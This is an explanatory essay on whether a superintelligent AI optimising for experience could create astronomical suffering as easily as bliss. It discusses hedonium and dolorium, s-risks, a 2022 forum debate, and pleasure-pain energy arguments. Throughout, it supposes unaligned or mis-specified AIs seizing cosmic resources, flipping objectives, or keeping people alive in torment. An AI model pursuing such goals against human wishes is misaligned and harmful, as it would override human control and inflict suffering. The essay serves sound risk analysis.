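# Whether optimising for conscious states could produce suffering at cosmic scale as readily as wellbeing

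## What it means to optimise for conscious states

A conscious-state optimiser is a hypothetical system, usually a very powerful artificial intelligence, whose final goal concerns what minds experience, such as producing as much pleasure or as much pain as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss such systems because a superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms the best humans in every area of expertise, could in principle pursue its goal across a large part of the reachable universe. Maximising pleasure might bring about something close to the best possible future, at least according to people who think pleasure is what matters, while maximising pain would bring about something close to the worst. The debate is over whether the terrible outcome is much harder to reach than the wonderful one, and over what "harder" means.

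### Valence, welfare and goals

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Barlassina, in *Valence*, lists orgasms and elation as pleasant, and pain and misery as unpleasant. According to Carruthers, in *On Valence*, researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals, which lets a creature weigh hunger against a sore foot, for example. They disagree about what valence is. One theory is that it is a kind of command directed at the experience itself ("more of this!" or "less of this!"), while Carruthers prefers the theory that it is a representation of how good or bad something is for the organism.

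Hedonism about welfare is the view that a life goes well or badly for the one who lives it only because of the pleasure and pain it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* covers a close relative, ethical hedonism, on which only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Hedonists can disagree about what pleasure is. Phenomenal accounts define it by how a state feels, and attitudinal accounts define it by an attitude the subject takes. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, for instance, holds that a sensation is a pleasure when the person having it both believes and desires that they are having it. A machine instructed to maximise pleasure would build different minds depending on which account it used. According to the entry, moral philosophers have given far more attention to pleasure than to pain, and a plausible theory of pleasure may not apply to pain, which is a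 reason for caution about treating the two as mirror images.

An optimiser is a system that searches the actions open to it for those that score best on some measure, which is its goal. Its power depends on how well it can do this in unfamiliar conditions. This is close to a standard definition of intelligence, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". VanRullen (2025) uses this definition in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*. It does not mention feeling, and VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions, though he allows that some high levels of intelligence might require the same algorithms as consciousness. If he is right that they are separate, a conscious-state optimiser could create minds that feel bliss or agony without feeling anything itself.

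### Seeking bliss, seeking agony, seeking something else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a machine whose final goal is hedonism, in a passage that Pablo Stafforini's website reproduces under the heading *Hedonium*. The machine turns matter into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To avoid wasting hardware, it leaves out any mental faculty that pleasure does not need, and it might end up simulating little more than reward circuitry. Few people would recognise this as the utopia they had hoped for, because it may contain no friendships or memories. A hedonist can reply that it contains more of the only thing worth having. Even an optimiser that aims at good experiences is therefore good only on a contested theory of value.

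The opposite of optimising for good experiences is optimising for bad ones. On paper, one can describe this by replacing "euphoria" with "agony" in Bostrom's account. The optimiser would still use computronium and strip away whatever the target experience does not need.

Most of the literature on AI catastrophe concerns a third kind of machine, one that is indifferent to experience, pursues some other goal and treats people as obstacles or raw material. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, which converts everything within reach into paperclips. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observed that earlier work had mostly treated human extinction caused by such a machine as the worst case. An indifferent machine might still cause suffering, for instance by creating sentient minds to use as tools, but suffering would not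 be its goal.

### Why the stakes are cosmic

All the pleasure and pain in Earth's history has run on a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The International Astronomical Union (IAU, 2015) set the nominal value of that output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of this, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*, and living things use only a little of what arrives. In *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*, Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues (2023) estimated that all of Earth's non-photosynthetic life, microbes included, respires at about 110 trillion watts. The Sun's output is about 3.5 trillion times that.

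Hoehler and colleagues give no separate figure for nervous systems, but an upper limit is easy to calculate. The brain takes about 8% of the body's energy in mice, 13% in monkeys and 20 to 25% in humans, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*. Even on the unrealistic assumption that all 110 terawatts went to animals, and that every animal's brain took as large a share of its energy as ours does, nervous systems would use about 27 terawatts. The Sun's output is 14 trillion times that. Human brains alone use roughly a quarter of a terawatt, since human bodies together use 1.07 terawatts.

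The Sun is one of about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, our local collection of galaxies, according to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom took an estimate that advanced technology could use a single star's energy to perform 10⁴² computing operations per second, and divided it by the 10¹⁷ or fewer that a human brain is thought to perform. That gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. His more cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans at 10¹⁰ per star, is 10²³ people.

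Bostrom was writing about how many lives worth living we lose by delay. But his calculation depends only on the number of minds, not on how they feel, and the same stars could power 10³⁸ miserable ones.

The gap between his two estimates, a factor of 10¹⁵, rests on the assumption that digital minds could be conscious. Computational functionalists think the right computations are enough for consciousness on any hardware. The biological naturalists discussed in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) think only the right kind of living system can be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative credences that current language models have the capacity for consciousness, which range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on such commitments. If the naturalists are right, an optimiser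 that filled the galaxy with computronium would produce neither bliss nor agony. Doubt about machine consciousness therefore reduces both the digital wellbeing and the digital suffering we should expect, without favouring either.

### Hedonium, dolorium and Shulman's accounting

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gave the two extreme products their names. Hedonium is computronium arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Dolorium is computronium arranged to produce the most pain per unit of energy. Write H for the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and D for the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Then, for a hedonistic utilitarian who wants to know whether colonising the galaxy would be a good thing, the sum is roughly:

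net pleasure ≈ (expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

where "expected" means weighted by probability, and the amounts are in joules spent.

The formula is meant to leave out nearly everything. It omits human and animal life because, as the solar figures suggest, this would be negligible compared with a civilisation that used a substantial share of its energy on either product. Shulman thought that even computronium built for other tasks would matter orders of magnitude less than either, because nobody would have tuned it for feeling.

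Suppose there is a 10% chance that a civilisation turns all its energy into hedonium, a 5% chance that it turns all of it into dolorium, and otherwise it makes neither. If H equals D, which is Shulman's default guess, the expected value of colonisation is 5% of the largest possible total. If D is twice H, the expected value is zero. By this accounting, the future is worth having when the ratio of expected hedonium to expected dolorium is larger than the ratio of D to H. Much of the debate is therefore about these two ratios, which nobody can measure.

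H and D are supposed to be facts about minds and energy, and the moral weighing comes afterwards. One commenter on Shulman's post said they would care more about D even if the two were equal. Shulman replied that people who give suffering extra weight need not dispute the physics. They differ from other utilitarians in how much hedonium they would demand in exchange for a given amount of dolorium.

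The minus sign assumes that pleasure in one place can cancel pain in another, which is contentious. Sotala and Gloor describe a widespread intuition that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture-level suffering. Someone who holds it will reject the subtraction, whatever the values of H and D. The formula is best read as a hedonistic utilitarian's calculation. Other people may want to know H and D without combining them.

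### S-risks and hyperexistential risks

Two terms for terrible futures recur in this literature, and they do not mean the same thing.

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor add that the suffering must vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. This definition depends only on the amount of suffering, not on what else the future contains, so they distinguish several cases that meet it. In the mildest, only a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, but that is still enough to vastly exceed all past suffering on Earth. In the worst, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of time. A classical utilitarian might accept the mildest case if it came with a much larger number of happy lives, but would never accept the worst.

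*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk for the same research group as Sotala and Gloor, introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, which is the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Daniel then noted an exception, a universe that is a quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone might regard our potential as fulfilled in that universe, so an s-risk would have occurred without an existential catastrophe. By Shulman's calculation, if H equals D and the energy is divided in the same proportions, the universe's net value is half the maximum.

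Hyperexistential risk is instead defined by comparing whole outcomes. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 page on AI alignment, uses the term for any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A classical utilitarian would not count Daniel's mixed universe as hyperexistential, because they would much prefer it to paperclips. An outcome can also be hyperexistential without being an s-risk. If a machine tormented everyone alive for a week before killing them and filling the universe with paperclips, the outcome would be worse than if it had killed them quickly, and so hyperexistential. But a week of torment for eight billion people may well fall short of "vastly exceeding" all the suffering in Earth's history, which an s-risk requires. A universe of dolorium would meet both definitions.

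### Five questions inside "as readily"

The claim that a superintelligence could produce cosmic suffering as readily as cosmic wellbeing could mean several things, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

They could mean how much energy or computation each outcome takes once a system is set on producing it. Of the five comparisons, only this one is directly between H and D. It leaves open whether any system will ever be set on producing either.

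The claim that suffering could be produced as readily as wellbeing could be about specification, meaning how much a designer has to get right to point a machine at either target. Even if both take the same resources to produce, that does not mean they are equally hard to specify. Bostrom's euphoria machine works from a definition of pleasure, and a bad definition would lead it to mass-produce something that feels like nothing. Yudkowsky thinks, and says he hopes, that hyperexistential catastrophes (fates worse than death) are a small target, because most simple goals would lead a machine to rearrange the universe in ways that merely kill us.

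Many people would like a universe full of happy minds. It is less obvious who would want one full of suffering minds, or would threaten to create it to get something else. Making machines obedient does not settle the question of motive, because an obedient machine does what its owner wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that aligning AI with human intent looks neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks.

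A team trying to build a machine that maximises wellbeing might, by mistake, build one that minimises it. A sign in its objective could be flipped, for example, or its goal could identify minds correctly but get wrong what is good for them. The risk depends on how much the machine people want differs in design from the one they would dread, and on how likely a mistake is to produce that particular difference.

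Finally, suffering or wellbeing could arise as a side effect of a system that aims at neither. Shulman's formula omits this because he estimates that computation not optimised for feeling produces very little of either per joule. Incidental suffering could rival that of dolorium only through a much larger amount of computation, which such a system might run if it controlled a galaxy.

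## The claim that if torture is implausible, so is utopia

In a 2022 comment thread, one participant found the idea of a superintelligence creating a hell far-fetched, and another replied bluntly that it could create a hell about as readily as a heaven. Neither worked out a position in detail, but their disagreement is instructive because only some of the reasons for doubting the hell apply equally to the heaven.

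### The 2022 exchange

In *Which possible AI impacts should receive the most additional attention?*, posted on 31 May 2022, David Johnston (2022) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources, which possible effects of AI besides human extinction deserved more attention. He already thought that advanced AI might cause extinction. He asked for answers almost concrete enough to bet on.

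Three hours later a user called Question Mark, whose profile reads "Suffering should not exist", proposed s-risks. They argued that even a small chance of a cosmic hell mattered because the outcome would be so bad, and the suffering might even be infinite. They suggested that it could happen if researchers only partly solved the alignment problem (a near miss), if malevolent people caused it, or if an AI reflected humanity's values so faithfully that it created religious hells.

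Guy Raveh, a mathematician, agreed that concrete ways for AI to cause great suffering deserve attention, but argued that suffering could not be infinite, because the universe has finitely many atoms and will eventually run out of usable energy. He also found it implausible that an unaligned AI would not just ignore what people want but keep them alive to torture them. He asked how, without some reason to expect this, the concern differed from Pascal's mugging, an argument for acting on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

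In the dispute about infinity, Question Mark replied that we can't rule out travel to other universes, and Raveh answered that we can't rule out God either. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that infinities "could go either way" for anyone who thinks that good things add up, since an endless future has room for endless happiness too. The comparison between torture and utopia still works if the amount of each is finite but cosmic in scale.

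In answer to the second objection, Question Mark wrote that the victims would not have to be people, because the argument concerned conscious entities in general. For a hedonistic utilitarian, they wrote, solving alignment would mean creating a superintelligence with "consciousness-centric values" that can create and preserve very pleasant states. If such a machine is realistically possible, they argued, one that creates large amounts of suffering "isn't necessarily that much less realistic". They ended with a stronger claim, the symmetry claim, that anyone who finds a superintelligence causing torture implausible must also find one creating a utopia implausible.

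Raveh replied, in *All of Question Mark's Comments + Replies*, "I believe neither is plausible by mistake." Question Mark answered that evolution had produced both happiness and suffering seemingly by mistake.

When told that he must doubt both outcomes, Raveh said that he did, but he doubted only that they would happen by accident, so he conceded less than it first appears. A utopia that someone builds on purpose could still be plausible. A hell that someone builds on purpose is possible too, and Question Mark had already mentioned malevolence. But if far more people want utopia than hell, Raveh can expect utopia to be much more likely than torture without contradicting himself.

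### The argument in steps

Let C be the proposition that a dominant AI has goals about experience. "Dominant" means powerful enough to decide what happens to most of the resources within reach. If C is true, the dominant AI is a conscious-state optimiser, but C leaves open whether it seeks good experiences or bad ones. With the unstated steps filled in, Question Mark's argument is roughly this:

1. A superintelligence will create a utopia if, and only if, C is true and its goal is to produce good experiences.
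2. A superintelligence will cause torture on a cosmic scale if, and only if, C is true and its goal is to produce bad experiences.
3. If C is true, the goal of producing bad experiences is not much less likely than the goal of producing good ones.
4. So torture on a cosmic scale is not much less likely than utopia.
5. If one outcome is not much less likely than another, anyone who finds the first implausible must find the second implausible.
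6. So anyone who finds torture on a cosmic scale implausible must find utopia implausible.

The conclusion implies that anyone who finds utopia plausible must find torture plausible too. This implication is meant to trouble people who hope for a wonderful future with AI and have never given much thought to a hellish one.

Question Mark asserted the conclusion but never quite asserted premise 3, writing only that the suffering-maker "isn't necessarily" much less realistic. This means that the gap between the two might be small, whereas the symmetry claim requires that it actually be small. If I haven't examined a coin, I can say that it isn't necessarily biased, but I can't conclude that it's fair. Question Mark's wording is compatible with a suffering-maker being ninety times less likely than a bliss-maker, or a million times.

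The abilities that the two machines share don't close the gap, because premise 3 is about likelihood. Both machines would have to recognise minds, know what makes an experience good or bad, create such experiences in huge numbers and prevent anyone from interfering. A superintelligence able to do all this for bliss could probably do it for agony. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows how to make a medicine usually knows enough to make a poison, but we don't conclude that pharmacists are about as likely to poison their customers as to treat them.

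Premise 5 is close enough to true. It can fail near a borderline, for example if someone calls anything under 1% implausible and puts torture at 0.9% and utopia at 1.1%, but such cases matter little. The serious problems are with premises 1 to 3.

### Which doubts carry over

Suppose for the moment that premises 1 and 2 are true, so that both outcomes require C. Then the probability of each is the probability of C multiplied by the probability, if C is true, that the AI's goal points in the relevant direction:

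P(bliss) = P(C) × P(bliss given C)

P(suffering) = P(C) × P(suffering given C)

P(C) appears in both lines, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio of bliss to suffering depends only on the direction the goal is likely to take.

Some invented numbers make the consequences easier to see. Their only purpose here is to test whether holding one belief commits a person to another. Raveh would not want anyone to take them as estimates, since he has written elsewhere that Bayesian reasoning is fundamentally correct but not useful in the contexts where effective altruists apply it.

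| | P(C) | Bliss given C | Suffering given C | P(bliss) | P(suffering) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doubt about C | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 90 |
| Much less doubt about C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 90 |
| Strong doubt about the direction | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 9,000 |

The bliss and suffering columns don't add up to 1 because an AI could optimise for some other feature of experience, such as variety or strangeness.

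When P(C) rises from 0.001 to 0.1, both outcomes become a hundred times more likely and the ratio between them stays at 90. Someone who dismisses cosmic torture because they think no dominant AI would care about experience must therefore discount utopia by the same factor. The symmetry claim succeeds against that person if premises 1 and 2 hold.

People who hold the views in the top and bottom rows both put the chance of suffering at 1 in 100,000, but they put the chance of bliss at less than 1 in 1,000 and at 9% respectively. They differ on bliss because they doubt torture for different reasons. In the bottom row, the doubt is about whether an AI that cared about experience would ever want the experiences to be bad, which doesn't make utopia less likely. So whether the implausibility of torture counts against utopia depends on why someone finds torture implausible.

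Raveh's original objection contains both kinds of doubt. He called it implausible that an unaligned AI would keep people alive at all, which is something like a doubt about C, since a machine indifferent to experience has no reason to keep anyone alive. He also doubted the direction when he called it implausible that the AI would torture them. Question Mark's reply addresses only the first doubt.

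*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* treats a question related to C as a key consideration for total utilitarians, namely whether unaligned AIs are less likely than the alternatives to be conscious or to bring consciousness about. One reason to expect them to care less about experience is that human utilitarians probably hold their view in part because they feel pleasure and pain themselves and empathise with others who do. An AI might have neither these feelings nor the empathy. If so, P(C) is low for any system that no one has deliberately given goals about experience.

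This suggests a complication that the table doesn't show. C could come true because designers choose a goal about experience or because an AI picks one up by accident, and whether the goal is likely to favour wellbeing or suffering may depend greatly on which happens.

The nearest thing to an argument for parity in the accidental case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI that acquires a small preference for all sorts of concepts in its training data. Unless it were somehow biased towards things that humans speak of fondly, they write, it "would care about Hell about as much as it cared about Heaven". This is premise 3 or close to it, but they offer it in a footnote to a scenario they don't believe in. They suspect that picking up preferences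 from whatever is around is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

Suppose that P(C) is 0.1 and that half of this comes from design and half from accident. Designed goals keep the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for bliss and 0.01 for suffering, while accidental goals have a probability of 0.3 for each. Bliss then has a total probability of 0.06 and suffering 0.0155, so bliss is only about four times as likely. Accidental goals account for nearly all of the probability of suffering.

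Now suppose Raveh persuades us that a dominant AI would never acquire such goals by mistake. If we remove the accidental half and keep the rest, bliss falls by a quarter, from 0.06 to 0.045, while suffering falls by 97%, from 0.0155 to 0.0005. Doubt about C affects both outcomes equally only if it applies evenly to all the ways C could come true, and "neither is plausible by mistake" is a doubt about one of them. Question Mark needed to reply either that accidents of this kind are plausible, which is presumably why they brought up evolution, or that people might aim at suffering on purpose.

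### Utopia without an AI that aims at experience

Premise 1 makes utopia depend on C, and there is little reason to accept this unless one is already a hedonistic utilitarian. Question Mark began by describing what alignment would involve "from the perspective of hedonistic utilitarianism", but by the final sentence had dropped that qualification and was writing about utopia in general. Most people who hope for a good future with AI imagine something more like a very capable assistant than a machine that maximises pleasure. The assistant would help people cure diseases and end poverty, and otherwise let them live as they like. It would need to care about what people want, or at least do as they ask, and good experiences would follow because people generally want them.

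In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill described a range of possible AIs. At one end is something like a hammer, which is an extension of its user's will. At the other is an AI with goals entirely its own, which might help you if you pay it or if it happens to want to. AIs near the hammer end could bring about utopia without C ever being true. Much practical alignment work already trains systems to help users with their tasks, which is very different from giving them a final goal about valence.

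Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a more ambitious design, an AI motivated to "do what we mean". Its goal would refer to humanity and to whatever humans are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser and better informed. Nobody would have to list human values one by one, and the goal would not have to mention experience. They think humanity could in principle build such an AI one day, but they call it a pipe dream with current methods, which grow AIs rather than craft them. If they are right, utopia by this route is unlikely any time soon. But this obstacle is unrelated to whether an AI would care about consciousness, so it doesn't support the symmetry claim.

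With this route included, the calculation becomes:

P(utopia) = P(C) × P(bliss given C) + P(not C) × P(utopia given not C)

In the top row of the table, P(C) is 0.001. If an AI with no goals about experience also has a 5% chance of bringing about a utopia by serving people's wishes, the total chance of utopia is about 5.1%, of which C contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone could therefore reject conscious-state optimisers altogether and remain almost as hopeful as before.

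A committed hedonist can resist this by setting a stricter standard for utopia. A galaxy of contented people pursuing their various projects contains far less pleasure than it could. If only something near the maximum counts as utopia, the assistant will rarely produce it, and utopia again depends on C, or at least on someone ordering an obedient machine to make hedonium. But the symmetry claim then applies only to people who accept this standard, and Raveh gave no sign that he does. He can say that he never expected a hedonium galaxy and still expects things to go well.

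### What a defender can still say

A defender of the symmetry claim can give up premise 1 and point out that premise 2 is false too. If utopia doesn't require an AI that aims at good experiences, torture doesn't require one that aims at bad ones. MacAskill makes the same point about the hammer, which will hit a nail or a person's head, whichever the user chooses.

Question Mark's original answer gave the example of an AI that builds religious hells because many people believe that sinners belong there. Such an AI would be serving human values, and its final goal need not refer to pain. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, told Question Mark in another discussion that much of the thinking about ambitious ways of teaching human values to machines concerns whether those methods are a good idea, including whether they would lead to religious hell.

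Other versions are less theological. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that gives people a small habitable world and satisfies all of their apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance, so that the world fills with cruelty. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists three sources of large-scale suffering from AI: human misuse, misaligned AI that nobody controls, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. It emphasises the last, because an AI that faithfully adopted our present values might lock in our moral blind spots. Raveh could be counting on an AI aligned with what people want, but on this view such an AI might itself produce suffering on a large scale.

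*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* answers more directly his doubt that an AI would keep people alive and torture them. It argues that preventing extinction is a much simpler target than ensuring that humans flourish, and that a system with no wish to hurt anyone could obey the command "keep humans alive" while trapping them in an unbearable existence. Frank_R, a commenter in the 2022 thread, suggested that an AI might also simulate Earth during the Black Death to study humans, or use learning algorithms that happen to suffer.

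Such examples show that torture, like utopia, could happen if C is false, but not how often it would. Yudkowsky and Soares say their examples aren't predictions and that they expect reality never to start down that path. Several of the examples, such as keeping humanity alive in misery, may also be too small to count as s-risks unless they last a very long time.

What the defender gains is a second term on the suffering side:

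P(torture) = P(C) × P(suffering given C) + P(not C) × P(torture given not C)

With P(C) still at 0.001 and the chance of utopia without C still at 5%, utopia is about 50 times as likely as torture if the chance of torture without C is 0.1%. If that chance is 2%, utopia is only about two and a half times as likely, and the symmetry claim begins to look reasonable. So the dispute depends on how often an AI with other goals, or with no goals beyond its users', would produce mass suffering. Question Mark's whole case was the formal similarity between a bliss-maker and an agony-maker, which has no bearing on that.

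A defender could also argue that utopia is less likely, rather than that torture is more likely. Question Mark argued elsewhere that building an aligned superintelligence probably takes more intelligence than building a random one, and that without alignment the first superintelligence will be whichever is easiest to build. If that's right, utopia may be implausible. But most random goals would lead to something like paperclips, so the argument gives little reason to think torture is more likely. Someone convinced by it would doubt both outcomes for separate reasons, whereas the symmetry claim requires that doubting one forces them to doubt the other.

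Claims that suffering is on a par with something other than utopia also don't support the symmetry claim. Sotala and Gloor, for example, argue that s-risks are comparable in probability and severity to risks of extinction. Someone could agree with them completely, putting extinction at 5% and an s-risk at 3%, and still reject the symmetry claim because they put utopia at 60%.

The defender's argument is strongest against a hedonistic utilitarian who hopes that someone will build a machine to maximise pleasure. This person accepts premise 1, because nothing short of such a machine would satisfy them. They can't appeal to doubts about C either, since they are trying to bring it about. In the first two rows of the table, raising P(C) from 0.001 to 0.1 would raise the chance of bliss from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 11, and the chance of cosmic agony from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. They may reply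 that a project aimed at bliss would also improve the ratio of bliss to agony, and it might. But then their hopes depend on the direction of the goal, and they need a reason to think that the machine would get it right.

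## Whether suffering and bliss cost the same to produce

How much bliss or agony a powerful machine could create depends on H and D, the most pleasure and the most pain that a joule of energy can produce. Shulman's default guess in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* was that H and D are equal. This matters because if D were a thousand times H, a hedonistic utilitarian would judge even a future with a hundred times more hedonium than dolorium to be terrible.

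### The case for parity

Shulman's main argument for equality is symmetry. A strong pleasure and a strong pain both have to reach conscious reflection, influence decisions and connect with memory, and he sees no reason why this should take more resources for one than for the other. He offers little other direct support. Much of his case explains why our own lives are a poor guide, even though the worst pains in them seem far stronger than the best pleasures.

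*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives a fuller version of the evolutionary explanation. Pleasure and pain evolved because they led animals to act in ways that helped them reproduce. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose all its future offspring. No meal or mating has as much at stake per second, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. To take invented numbers, suppose an animal can expect four more surviving offspring, and one mating in twenty produces a survivor. An animal that dies loses four expected offspring, while one that mates gains 0.05, so the loss is 80 times the gain. If the intensity of a feeling roughly follows the stakes, agony will be much stronger than ecstasy.

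Engineered minds need not inherit this. Hedonium and dolorium don't have to find food or escape from fires, so their designers can turn up pleasure or pain as far as the hardware allows.

Christiano (2020), in *Hedonic asymmetries*, gave another explanation. An animal that sometimes feels pain for no good reason will avoid a few harmless things, which does it little harm. An animal that discovers how to feel great pleasure without doing anything useful will do it again and again, and may neglect everything else. Natural selection has therefore made such pleasure hard to get, for example through boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasures. Ways of feeling pointless pain have remained because animals don't look for them. Christiano thinks it possible, though unlikely, that evolution found a universal limit on pleasure, so that no outcome could be as good as the worst ones are bad. He doubts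 it because the limit only had to hold for our ancestors, and future engineers will be much cleverer.

Shulman made a similar point in a later online discussion. He conceded that extreme pain is cheaper and easier to cause than extreme pleasure with present technology, but he didn't expect this to last. He thought engineers with fine control over a nervous system, or a digital version of one, could strengthen pleasures until people would accept a second of the most intense pain in exchange for roughly a second of pleasure. He compared this to giving hearing to someone born deaf. The person would be able to hear both music and painful noise, and whoever installed the new sense could set how strongly each was felt.

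If these explanations are right, the awfulness of the worst human pains is weak evidence that D is greater than H. But this doesn't show that H equals D, and we still don't know how the two compare.

### Running pain in reverse

A positive argument for parity needs something like the assumption that every program that produces pain has a counterpart that produces the same amount of pleasure for the same energy, and vice versa. The counterpart of dolorium then yields D units of pleasure per joule. Hedonium is the most efficient source of pleasure, so H ≥ D. The same reasoning starting from hedonium gives D ≥ H, so H = D.

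An imperfect mirror gives a weaker result. If a state's counterpart never needs more than 10% extra energy, the ratio of D to H is between about 0.91 and 1.1. If we could always turn pleasure into equal pain without using more energy, but not the reverse, we would learn only that D is at least as large as H.

How good might the mirror be? Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, set out the processes that make up suffering beside those that make up happiness. Some of his pairs are:

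| Process | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The brain judges the situation painful | The brain judges the situation pleasurable |
| Learning | Less inclined to repeat the action | More inclined to repeat the action |
| Memory | Strong traumatic memories | Strong joyful memories |
| Behaviour | Tries to escape | Tries to continue |
| Thought | "This is awful!" | "This is wonderful!" |
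| Hormones | Stress hormones | "Good" hormones |

He then wrote a dialogue between a defender of symmetry and a critic. The defender claims that for most of the list, flipping the sign of the pain version gives the pleasure version. The critic replies that pain's effects on the body, such as hormonal changes, don't obviously mirror those of pleasure. The defender doubts that these changes account for most of what is bad about suffering. The critic then argues that avoiding something is a different kind of impulse from seeking it, and the defender answers that "make it stop" and "make it continue" look symmetric enough.

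The last example in the dialogue is a simple learning program that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 offsets one of 0.3. The critic replies that the neutral point is arbitrary, and that someone who set it at 1 would have to count nearly all of the program's experience as suffering.

The defender has the stronger case on most of these points. Tomasik also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who observed that pleasure and pain both make it hard to think about anything else and both teach a creature how to behave next time. In a computer, storing −0.2 takes no more memory than storing +0.2. And if valence is a kind of command, as some philosophers think, issuing "less of this!" should take about as many resources as issuing "more of this!"

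Tomasik finds the processes that produce suffering and happiness fairly symmetric in principle, although his own values don't favour that conclusion. He believes that no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme torture, and his case would have been easier to make if suffering were inherently stronger than happiness.

The argument's weakness is that nobody knows which of these processes produce feeling. Flipping every sign in a suffering mind might produce a mind that feels as good as the original felt bad, or one that acts delighted but feels much less.

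### Order, disorder and Gwern's objection

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objected to Shulman's symmetry between pleasure and pain in the comments on his post. He argued that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and asked why we should expect as many pleasurable mental states as painful ones. He added that stimulating the peripheral nerves can cause horrific pain, whereas neuroscience suggests that pleasure is hard to induce.

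When Shulman replied that his post had already covered such arguments, Gwern restated the objection in terms of entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements of a thing's parts produce the same overall state. A tidy room has low entropy because few arrangements of its contents count as tidy. If pleasure is a low-entropy state and pain a high-entropy one, pleasure will always be harder to create and maintain, no matter who engineers it.

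Shulman answered that the connection between pain and disorder comes from evolution. An injured body is more disordered than a healthy one, and animals evolved to feel pain when something goes wrong. Artificial minds don't have to share this connection. He explained the nerves similarly. Damage happens at a particular place, where a nerve can detect it, while good things are harder to identify, so selection favoured a more direct route for pain.

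This seems right. The disorder is in the burned hand, but the suffering takes place in a working brain, which is highly ordered. If the brain became disordered enough, the person would feel nothing. It is also doubtful that a state takes more resources to produce because it is rarer. Almost none of the possible computer files of a given size are recordings of music, yet storing a recording takes no more energy than storing noise of the same length. Finding the right file may take a lot of work, but it only has to be done once.

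Gwern ended by asking whether the minds are isolated or connected to the outside world. If a mind wants the universe to be a certain way and receives accurate information about it, satisfying that mind takes as much work as rearranging the universe. He is correct about satisfying wants, but hedonium needs no information about the outside world and can be as isolated as its designers like. The objection matters more to someone whose utopia must contain real achievements or friendships, because they will have to spend resources on things that H doesn't measure.

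### What a unit of pleasure would be

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replied to Shulman five years later. He argues that we can't assess whether H equals D because it is so unclear what either one measures. He doesn't dispute that future beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can.

Knutsson asks us to imagine someone who wonders whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. If we call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", the question is whether a joule produces as many fearons as pridons. We have no idea how to begin answering it, because nobody has said what a unit of either would be. Knutsson doesn't claim that pleasure and pain are exactly like this, but he thinks anyone who subtracts one from the other should explain what the numbers stand for. Better instruments wouldn't help if pleasure and pain aren't quantities that we can add and subtract.

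One of the main academic proposals is to measure feelings in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can detect. Experimenters could perhaps ask people to report such differences in moderate pleasures. It is much less clear what would count as one for a fish, and less clear still for hardware that nobody has designed. Knutsson also worries that a machine built to maximise just noticeable differences might in a sense cheat. If two minds have equally bad worst agonies, but one can distinguish ten grades of feeling between comfort and agony and the other a thousand, then by this measure the second suffers a hundred times as much. A designer could therefore raise the score just by enabling a mind to distinguish more grades.

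In ordinary life, pleasure and pain seem easier to compare than fear and pride. Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that when people weigh their own interests day to day, they assume a finite ratio between all the pleasures and pains they can experience. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen gives the example of eating bread, which might be pleasant for four slices, neutral for the next two and painful after the seventh. Such examples make it hard to believe that the comparison is meaningless, but they concern mild experiences in one person and don't supply a unit that would apply to a machine.

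Shulman suggested looking at the choices agents make and the number of neurons involved, or their equivalents. Knutsson asks how either supports H = D. Counting neurons helps only if we already know which pleasure is the same size as which pain.

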